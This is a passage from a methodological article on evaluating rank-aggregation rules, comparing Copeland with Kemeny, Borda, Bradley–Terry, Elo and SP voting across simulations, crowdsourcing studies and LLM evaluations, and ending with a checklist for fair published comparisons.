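Copeland and Kemeny stay next to each other throughout, while Borda moves from best to worst. The reason lies in the maximum likelihood estimator for this model, which weights each pair by the logarithm of the odds of a correct toss. If β is 0, all the weights are equal and the estimator is Kemeny. If β equals α, a pair's weight is proportional to the distance between the two items, and the estimator is Borda.

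If the coin is right 75 percent of the time for neighbouring items, the odds of ordering them correctly are 3 to 1. Kemeny is then ideal if the odds are also 3 to 1 for items two places apart, and Borda is ideal if they are 9 to 1, or 90 percent. The actual figure in the first row of the table is 88 percent, close to Borda's ideal. In the second row, Borda's ideal would be 88 percent and Kemeny's 73 percent, so the actual 79 percent favours Kemeny.

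Copeland's small lead over Kemeny should be treated with caution. Truchon and Gordon usually averaged the rankings that tied for the Kemeny optimum, which can leave items tied. With a constant coin accuracy of 60 percent, Copeland also returned the exact true ranking more often than Kemeny. No rule can beat Kemeny on that measure if Kemeny's ties are broken at random, so Copeland's lead probably comes from how the study handled ties.

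The measure of error can also favour rules that leave ties. In one variant, Truchon and Gordon squared the number of errors involving each skater. A tie between two neighbours then adds a quarter of a point to the error, while breaking it at random adds half a point on average. Borda leaves many ties, and in the setting of the second row, squaring the errors moved it from last or second-last place to first in most cases with eight or more skaters.

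With only three judges and the accuracies in the first row, Borda was the worst rule for up to five skaters and the best for eight or more. Small panels often produce Borda ties. If two judges rank A, B, C and the third ranks B, C, A, A and B tie with four points each, but Copeland and Kemeny return A, B, C.

### Puzzles and dots

Simulated judges err in the way the programmer chooses. Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, tested voting rules on real errors by giving workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two tasks with known answers:

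- **Sliding puzzles.** Workers saw four scrambled 3-by-3 puzzles and ranked them by the smallest number of moves needed to solve them. The numbers were three moves apart, such as 7, 10, 13 and 16.
- **Dots.** Workers ranked four pictures by their number of dots, for example 200, 205, 210 and 215.

The researchers could make each task harder by using puzzles further from the solution or pictures with more similar numbers of dots. They created 40 sets of items at each of four difficulty levels and collected about 20 rankings per set, or 3,200 rankings per task. They then applied each rule to random groups of 10 voters.

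The study compared plurality, Borda, maximin, Kemeny and a method based on the Thurstone model, which assumes that each voter perceives every item's true value with normally distributed noise. It did not test Copeland. For the whole ranking, plurality and maximin made noticeably more errors than the other three, none of which was clearly best. For the top item alone, Borda was consistently among the worst rules, and plurality was never the worst.

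In simulations with the Mallows and Thurstone models, Mao and colleagues found that plurality was the worst rule for choosing the top item and Borda one of the best. Rankings from real workers reversed this result. The researchers had expected the puzzle results to differ from the models because some workers put in far more effort than others, and a few wrote programs to find the answers. The result for dots surprised them more because nobody seemed to have a better method than looking at the pictures.

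Copeland would probably have been close to Kemeny in these experiments, since both follow the pairwise majorities when these form a single order. But with 10 voters, an even number, some pairs would have tied. If each voter orders a pair correctly with probability 0.6, the pair ties about 20 percent of the time with 10 voters and about 12 percent with 20. Neither Copeland nor Kemeny can separate a tied pair directly, while Borda can often do so using the two items' results against the others. This may partly explain why Borda made the fewest errors in the noisiest simulations, even under the Mallows model.

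Running Copeland on the same votes would fill the gap. PrefLib's *Mechanical Turk Dots* dataset contains the rankings of the dot pictures and their true order. The public files combine the 40 sets at each difficulty level, but the separate sets are available on request.

### Minimising the worst case

Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015), in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, did include Copeland when they used the puzzle and dot data to test a new kind of rule. Their rule makes no assumption about how voters err. It needs only a limit *t* on the voters' average Kendall tau distance from the truth, and works in two steps:

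1. List every ranking whose average distance from the votes is at most *t*. One of these must be the true ranking.
2. Return the ranking whose greatest distance from any ranking on the list is smallest.

In an example from the paper, two of five voters rank A > B > C, and the other three rank A > C > B, B > A > C and C > A > B. If *t* is 1.5, the possible true rankings are A > B > C, A > C > B and B > A > C. The rule returns A > B > C, which differs from each of these on at most one pair. Copeland and Kemeny also return A > B > C.

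The result is never more than 2*t* pairs from the truth. Each ranking on the list is within an average distance of *t* from the votes, so no two can be more than 2*t* apart. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that, for a wide range of cases, no rule can guarantee a smaller distance. Kemeny has the same guarantee and doesn't need *t* as an input, because its ranking has the smallest average distance from the votes and is therefore always on the list.

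On the puzzles and dots, the new rule had clearly lower errors than all 11 established rules, including Copeland, Borda, Kemeny and Slater. The graphs group those 11 together, so they don't show how Copeland compared with the others.

The comparison also unfairly favors the new rule. The researchers calculated *t* for each set of votes from the true ranking, so its value in effect shows whether Kemeny's ranking is correct. If it is correct, *t* equals the smallest average distance that any ranking can have. The list then contains only Kemeny's ranking, unless there are ties, and the new rule returns it. If Kemeny's ranking is wrong, *t* is larger and the rule considers alternatives.

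Procaccia and colleagues also tried inaccurate values of *t*, and the new rule still won when these were moderately too high. But they set each value by multiplying the gap between the true *t* and the smallest possible distance. This gap is zero when Kemeny is right and stays zero when multiplied, so the inaccurate values contain the same hint. A fair test would use one value of *t* for all the sets, estimated from other questions.

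### Consistency in place of accuracy

When nobody knows the true ranking, researchers need another way to compare rules. Berker and colleagues split the voters into two groups and pick the rule whose results for the two groups agree best. They count a tie in either result as half a disagreement, because otherwise a rule that left every item tied would look perfectly consistent. Copeland's ties would therefore count against it, but their experiments did not include Copeland.

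They first checked consistency against simulated data with a known true ranking. They ran 50 simulated votes per noise model, and in each vote 100 voters each ranked 10 of 100 items. Rules whose rankings agreed more between the two halves also came closer to the true ranking, and Kemeny did best on both measures under the Mallows model. This supports using consistency to compare rules when voters err independently, but voters who share an error can be consistently wrong.

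On real data, the best rule varied. Berker and colleagues analysed 25 city elections and found that in 21 of them at least one rule gave identical rankings for both halves in every split, though not always the same one. They also tested rules on data from the ALMA radio telescope in Chile, where 1,635 reviewers each ranked 10 of 1,635 proposals for observing time. Borda was among the most consistent rules there and Kemeny did notably worse, but the search for a Kemeny ranking was limited to 15 minutes per split, which may have caused some of the difference.

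The telescope data also illustrate Copeland with very sparse votes. Each proposal appeared in 10 rankings, which gave it 90 comparisons spread over 1,634 possible opponents, so reviewers compared at most 5.5 percent of the pairs. If reviewers compared no pair more than once, each majority would be a single reviewer's opinion. A proposal's wins minus losses would then be its Borda score doubled and shifted by a constant, so Copeland and Borda would give the same ranking. Reviewers probably did compare some pairs more than once, but most majorities would still have contained too few votes to cancel individual reviewers' errors.

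An organiser can restrict this method to Condorcet-consistent rules. Berker and colleagues prove that if every candidate rule is pairwise-majority consistent, so is the overall method. A drawback is that moving an item up in some votes can make it fall in the final ranking, because the method may then select a different rule.

### Average scores as the true ranking

Researchers who rank AI systems face the same problem, because there may be no definite best language model. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) used average accuracy as a substitute for a true ranking. They gave 20 language models four sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, had each model try every problem 80 times, and ranked the models by 72 methods, including Copeland.

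Most methods largely agreed with the ranking by average accuracy. Their average Kendall tau correlation with it was between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on the problem set, and between 19 and 34 methods matched it exactly. The lowest correlations, between 0.68 and 0.79, came from a few voting rules, such as variants of maximin, and from methods that give difficult problems more weight.

Some of this agreement follows from arithmetic. The voting rules used counts of how often one model solved a problem that the other failed. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 problems and model B solves 50, with 40 solved by both. A then beats B on 20 problems and loses on 10, and the margin of 10 equals the difference between 60 and 50. This is true for any two models, because the problems that both solve cancel out. The majorities therefore always follow average accuracy and can't form a cycle, so Copeland computed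 from these counts must return the same ranking. The study can't show whether Copeland is more or less accurate than averaging.

The two can differ if each problem counts as one voter that ranks the models by how often they solve it. Suppose A solves two problems 60 percent of the time and never solves a third, while B solves each of the three 50 percent of the time. A beats B by two problems to one, but B has the higher average, 50 percent against 40. Which model is better depends on whether the user cares more about doing better on most problems or about the total number of correct answers.

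### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Many rankings of language models use Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each comparison, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, with larger changes when the result is unexpected. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) criticises Elo because newer comparisons count more than older ones, so the same results in a different order can produce a different ranking.

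The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fitting all the ratings at once. On the usual scale, a model with rating *r* beats one with rating *s* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*s* − *r*)/400)).

*SocialGym* (2026), which ranks language models by their results in games against each other, uses Bradley–Terry instead of Elo partly for this reason. Its fitting method also keeps ratings close to the average of 1,000 when there are few results. Copeland doesn't adjust for the number of results, so a single win counts as much as a hundred wins out of a hundred.

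If every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry without that adjustment ranks items by their total wins across individual comparisons, as Borda does. It can therefore disagree with Copeland even when there is no cycle. Suppose each pair of three models is compared 100 times. A beats B and C by 51 to 49 each, and B beats C by 90 to 10. Copeland puts A first because A beats both other models. Bradley–Terry puts B first because B wins 139 comparisons and A only 102. A's two narrow victories could easily be due to chance, so Bradley–Terry's ranking is easier to defend here.

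If the pairs meet unequally often, Bradley–Terry also accounts for the strength of each item's opponents, which Copeland ignores. But Bradley–Terry assumes a single number can describe each item's strength. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all equally often, the model gives all three the same rating and predicts an even chance in every match. Copeland also ties them, but the majority graph shows the cycle.

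These differences may hardly matter when the systems are far apart. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) ranked the entries in a contest for AI agents by Elo, Copeland, ranked pairs and iterative maximal lotteries, a randomised Condorcet method. Across all the entries, the choice of method changed the middle of the ranking but not the top or bottom. When the six finalists played each other, all four methods put the same three agents first, second and third.

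This agreement doesn't show that the order is correct. The top three Elo ratings were 1,561, 1,538 and 1,533. On the usual scale, the first agent would beat the second about 53 percent of the time, and the second would beat the third about 51 percent. All four methods used results from the same contest, so a lucky run of matches could have skewed all four rankings in the same way.

### One judge, many comparisons

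*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) had a language model compare texts in pairs and ranked them by Copeland score. The model's answer could depend on which text it saw first, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They also used the scores to estimate how often the model made mistakes. With four texts and no mistakes, the scores should be 3, 1, −1 and −3, and a departure from this pattern reveals contradictory judgments. The pattern shows only that the judgments are consistent, since a model that always preferred the longer text would also produce it.

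*Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) compared Copeland with Elo and Bradley–Terry on competition mathematics problems with known answers. Many language models produced solutions, and a separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged pairs of solutions with different answers. Each method used these judgments to choose one final answer, so the study tests only the top item, not a full ranking.

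Averaged over four competitions and three sample sizes, Copeland chose the correct answer 85.0 percent of the time, compared with 86.2 percent for Bradley–Terry and 80.7 percent for Elo. Taking the most common answer was right 94.8 percent of the time and beat Copeland in all 12 settings. In each competition, Copeland was less accurate with half the available solutions than with a tenth of them. In the worst case, its accuracy fell from 84.1 to 68.3 percent.

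One likely reason is that all the comparisons come from the same judge. If that judge finds a particular mistake convincing, it may prefer the wrong answer in every comparison, and a larger sample is more likely to contain such an answer. Copeland also ignores how many models gave each answer, although this count is strong evidence of which answer is right when most of the models are competent.

The results changed when Yao and colleagues repeated the test on one competition, using only solutions from the lowest-scoring models.

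| Number of weakest models | Single solutions correct | Most common answer | Copeland | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.2% | 19.6% | 26.7% | 24.3% | 27.0% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 29.5% | 34.3% | 32.0% | 36.3% |
| 10 | 26.9% | 43.0% | 59.3% | 46.3% | 60.0% |
| 15 | 34.3% | 54.7% | 69.2% | 48.7% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 40.9% | 71.5% | 70.8% | 52.7% | 70.7% |
| 30 | 52.1% | 83.3% | 63.7% | 44.7% | 60.7% |

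When few solutions are correct, a judge that can recognise a good argument is more useful than a count of answers. Copeland beats the most common answer by 16 percentage points with 10 models, but loses to it by almost 20 with 30 models. The study's best method, which gives the paper its name, combines the pairwise judgments with separate scores for each solution and averages 97.1 percent over the 12 settings in the main test.

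### When the choice of rule matters

Copeland's results in these studies depend more on where the comparisons come from than on which rules it is compared with. When several independent voters rank every item, Copeland with Borda tie-breaking is about as accurate as Kemeny, at least in the skating simulations. Whether Borda does better than both depends on how much easier it is to order items that are far apart in the ranking than items that are next to each other. This can't be determined from the number of voters or items, so comparing a new method with only one of these rules may make it look better than it is.

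The choice of method hardly matters when voters are very accurate. In the skating simulations with a coin accuracy of 90 percent, the rules returned a wrong ranking less than 1 percent of the time in all cases but one. The choice also matters little when all the judgments come from a single unreliable judge. In the main mathematics test, Bradley–Terry's average lead over Copeland was about one percentage point, while counting the models' answers instead of using the judge added almost nine more.

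## Setting up a fair comparison with Copeland

A new method can beat Copeland because it uses margins, receives more votes or breaks ties using the answer key, even if the idea behind it doesn't help. Each step below rules out one such explanation, and readers can usually tell from a published comparison which steps the researchers skipped.

### Choose the baselines

A fair comparison should include at least three vote-only rules run on the same votes: Copeland with random tie-breaking, a rule that uses margins (Kemeny or ranked pairs), and Borda.

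Suppose Copeland reaches a correlation of 0.50 with the true ranking, Kemeny 0.58 and the new method 0.60. Kemeny then achieves four fifths of the new method's gain over Copeland using only the votes. Borda is also worth including because it can beat both Copeland and Kemeny when items far apart in the true ranking are much easier to order than adjacent ones.

A results table with Copeland as the only vote-only rule suggests that a step was skipped. Hosseini and colleagues avoided this in the *Partial Preferences* study by including Schulze.

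### Take away the extra information

The next step is to run the new method on votes alone. If the program can't run without predictions, you can copy each voter's own ranking into the prediction field. The predictions then add no information beyond the votes, so any remaining gain comes from how the program handles the votes or from a leak of the true order.

This test would expose the labelling problem in SP voting. With copied predictions and the *Partial Preferences* settings, the item labelled *a* would win 99.8 percent of the time even if 16 voters voted by coin toss.

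The baseline should also use votes from the same people as the new method. For the four-item questions in SP-Rank, Hosseini and colleagues report that Copeland had a correlation of 0.15 when it used votes from participants who also predicted a ranking, and 0.23 when it used votes from those who predicted only a top choice. The difference may be due to chance, but it is as large as some reported improvements.

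### Match the budget

A fair study reports results for equal numbers of answers and for equal participant time, because predictions take time, as Hosseini and colleagues found in the study with the four countries. The first comparison shows which method gets more out of each answer, but an organiser deciding which method to pay for should use the second.

Suppose a vote takes 40 seconds, and a vote with a prediction takes 60. Twenty votes with predictions then take as much time as 30 plain votes. If voters order a pair correctly with probability 0.55, the ten additional votes raise the chance of a correct majority from 67 to 71 percent. If the probability is 0.45, they lower it from 33 to 29 percent. The additional votes therefore help Copeland only on pairs that voters are more likely than not to order correctly.

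A fair comparison should also include training time. Participants in that study answered five questions after each tutorial, so each extra minute of tutorial added 12 seconds per answer.

A paper that gives the number of answers but no response times has made only half of this comparison.

### Fit the settings on other questions

Choosing a method's adjustable settings can fit it to the peculiarities of the questions used to choose them. Copeland has no settings, so it can't gain this advantage. Researchers should therefore choose the settings on one set of questions and report results only for a different set.

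A random split of questions into fitting and test sets may not be enough if questions share items. In the 36-item study, each group of six items supplied two five-item questions with four items in common. If one is used for fitting and the other for testing, the fitting data already includes four of the five test items. It is safer to hold out whole groups, or to fit on countries and films and test on paintings.

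The number of test questions is the first thing to check. If it equals the total number of questions, the test set includes the questions used for fitting. *Partial Preferences* describes searching for α and β over data from all three domains and doesn't mention separate test questions.

### Find the ceiling and average the ties

Before using real votes, researchers should first run the program with perfect answers to every question. The resulting score is the ceiling, the best that the design allows, and it can be well below 1 if many pairs of items never appear together. In the 36-item study, the ceiling for Copeland was a correlation of 0.86. A paper should report this ceiling and the number of pairs that voters compared. A score clearly above the ceiling points to an error or a leak.

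Such a leak is most likely to come from tie-breaking. The simulations in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) break ties in favour of the lower-numbered candidate, which is harmless there because a study of manipulation needs no true ranking. But researchers who simulate noisy votes often number the candidates in their true order, as Truchon and Gordon did, and the same tie-breaking rule would then resolve every tie correctly.

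Drawing one random tie-break avoids the bias but adds noise. The average Kendall tau distance over all random tie-breaks is easy to calculate by counting each tied pair as half an error. If *k* items share first place and the true best item is among them, the rule scores 1/*k* for identifying the top item. When Kemeny has several optimal rankings, the program should also average their errors instead of keeping the first ranking it finds.

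### Choose the measure in advance

An example from the *Partial Preferences* paper shows how much the measure matters. The true ranking is A, B, C, D, and a method returns B, A, D, C.

| Measure | Score | Expected from a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top item correct | 0 | 0.25 |
| Share of the true top two in the returned top two | 1 | 0.50 |
| Share of pairs in the correct order | 0.67 | 0.50 |
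| Share of neighbouring pairs in the correct order | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Whole ranking correct | 0 | 0.04 |

Which measure comes first should depend on the organiser's purpose. Someone awarding a single prize needs the top item, while someone producing a league table needs the whole order. Truchon and Gordon also used measures that give more weight to mistakes near the top. With four items, one of these penalises swapping the first two twice as heavily as swapping the last two. If a paper leads with an unusual measure and puts the common ones in an appendix, the appendix is worth checking.

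All methods must also produce the same kind of output. Unlike a ranking, a majority graph can contain a cycle, so scoring one method on its graph and another on its ranking can give different scores to two methods with identical pairwise decisions. In the study with the four countries, a fair comparison would have scored both Copeland's majority graph and the graph from SP voting.

### Count questions, not answers

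A voting rule makes one decision per question, however many people answer it. With 60 questions, a success rate near one half has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Treating the 1,200 answers to those questions as the sample would shrink this to 1.4 points and make differences due to chance look real.

Because both methods answer the same questions, they should be compared question by question. Suppose that, out of 60 questions, only the new method finds the top item on 12 and only Copeland finds it on four. The new method is 13 percentage points more accurate, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8 percent of the time.

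Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, should also resample whole questions. Resampling only the answers within each question shows how the result might change with other voters, but not with other questions. The *Partial Preferences* paper reports bootstrap intervals but not what was resampled.

Questions that share items are not independent either, so the 12 questions per domain in that study amount to six separate groups. The full lists give only three results, one per domain.

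### Report how often the majority was right

Copeland can score low because the voters shared an error or because there were too few of them. To help readers tell which, a study should report the share of pairs on which the majority was right, both with all the votes and with half of them. If the share is higher with all the votes, the crowd needs more voters, and if it is lower, voters share errors on many pairs.

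The share can also stay level because some pairs improve while others get worse. The sizes of the wrong majorities help detect this, because 20 voters who guess produce a wrong majority of 15 to 5 or more on only about 2 percent of pairs.

### Simulate both kinds of crowd

A small simulation can show where a new method should help before anyone pays for answers. The following design covers crowds that guess, crowds that share an error and crowds that are merely noisy:

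- **Items:** four, in a random order in the data file.
- **Informed voters:** 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 95 percent of the crowd, with an accuracy of 0.9 on neighbouring items.
- **Other voters:** an accuracy of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 on neighbouring items.
- **Crowd size:** 20, 100, 500 and 1,500 voters.
- **Runs:** 10,000 for each combination, with every method receiving the same votes.

With 10,000 runs, a success rate of one half has a standard error of half a percentage point, or 1 percent of the estimate. Truchon and Gordon aimed for this precision in most of their simulations.

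The votes can be drawn from a Mallows model with φ = (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 1/9 for the informed voters and 1.5, 1 and 2/3 for the others. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025) gives the same conversion but describes *p* as the accuracy on any pair, which holds only for neighbours in the true ranking. At φ = 1.5, voters order the top and bottom of four items correctly only 28 percent of the time. Copeland therefore needs more than 20 percent informed voters to order neighbours correctly, but about 31 percent to order the top and bottom items correctly.

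The table shows how often the majority orders one neighbouring pair correctly, counting a tie as half. A correct program should reproduce these figures. The last column shows what SP voting does with unlimited voters if α = 0.65, β = 0.35 and everyone correctly predicts which order will get more votes.

| Accuracy of the others | Informed share | 20 voters | 100 voters | 1,500 voters | SP voting |
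|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5% | 25% | 7% | under 0.1% | right |
| 0.4 | 30% | 67% | 84% | over 99.9% | wrong |
| 0.5 | 5% | 57% | 66% | 94% | wrong |
| 0.5 | 30% | 86% | 99% | over 99.9% | wrong |
| 0.6 | 5% | 85% | 99% | over 99.9% | wrong |
| 0.6 | 30% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | right |

With these predictions, SP voting reverses every majority smaller than 65 percent, whether right or wrong. A simulation that covered only the first row would make the method look like a complete success. The predictions add no information beyond the vote counts, so SP voting can benefit only if its settings reflect how large correct and incorrect majorities tend to be.

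The simulation therefore has to vary the predictions as well as the votes. Voters could give their own ranking as their prediction, predict the most common ranking correctly, or infer a prediction from a private clue, as in the theory of SP voting. An advantage that appears under only one of these assumptions depends on real voters behaving that way.

### Avoid settings that decide the result

Some simulations are so easy that they don't distinguish good methods from bad ones. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) found that Kemeny recovered the true ranking in every instance at φ = 0.3. In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026), Borda and Copeland performed almost identically with 1,000 voters, seven items and φ between 0.3 and 0.9. Smaller crowds and noisier votes would make the test harder. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*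 (2024) surveys the crowd sizes and noise models that earlier studies used.

The noise model can also favour a particular rule. When Berker and colleagues simulated votes from several models, the maximum likelihood rule for each model tended to come closest to the truth. Votes from a Mallows model therefore favour Kemeny, which is the maximum likelihood rule for that model. Repeating the simulation with a Plackett–Luce model shows whether the result depends on the noise model.

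If φ stays fixed as the number of items grows, the simulated voters become more accurate. At φ = 2/3, the average voter gets 36 percent of the pairs wrong with four items but 10 percent with 36 items. This can make a method seem to work better on long lists. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) generally recommends a normalised version of the model, which adjusts φ to the length of the list.

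### Recognise a real advantage

The clearest evidence that a new method improves on Copeland comes from crowds whose majority is wrong. As the number of voters in these crowds grows, Copeland should get worse and the new method better. The new method should also do no worse than Copeland when the majority is right, since an organiser usually can't tell whether it is.

When a crowd leans towards the truth, every sensible rule becomes more accurate with more votes, so a new method's only possible advantage is reaching the same accuracy with fewer. The useful comparison is therefore how many votes, or minutes of participants' time, each method needs to reach that accuracy. If the new method needs 100 answers and Kemeny needs 150, the new method's extra question is worthwhile only if it adds less than 50 percent to the time each answer takes.

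In both cases, the gain should disappear when the program receives copied predictions. If the gain remains, the extra information did not produce it, though the method may still be a good way to combine votes.

### A checklist for published comparisons

1. Does the new method beat Kemeny, ranked pairs or Schulze, and Borda, or only Copeland?
2. How does it perform on the same votes without the extra information?
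3. Did each method get the same number of answers, and how much time did they take?
4. Did the researchers choose the settings on questions that they left out of the results?
5. How did the program break ties and label pairs, and could the order of the data file reveal the answer?
6. How many pairs did voters compare, and what score would perfect answers get?
7. Do all methods produce the same kind of output, scored by the same measure?
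8. Do the confidence intervals treat questions, or groups of questions with common items, as the sample?
9. On what share of pairs was the majority right, and did that share rise with more votes?
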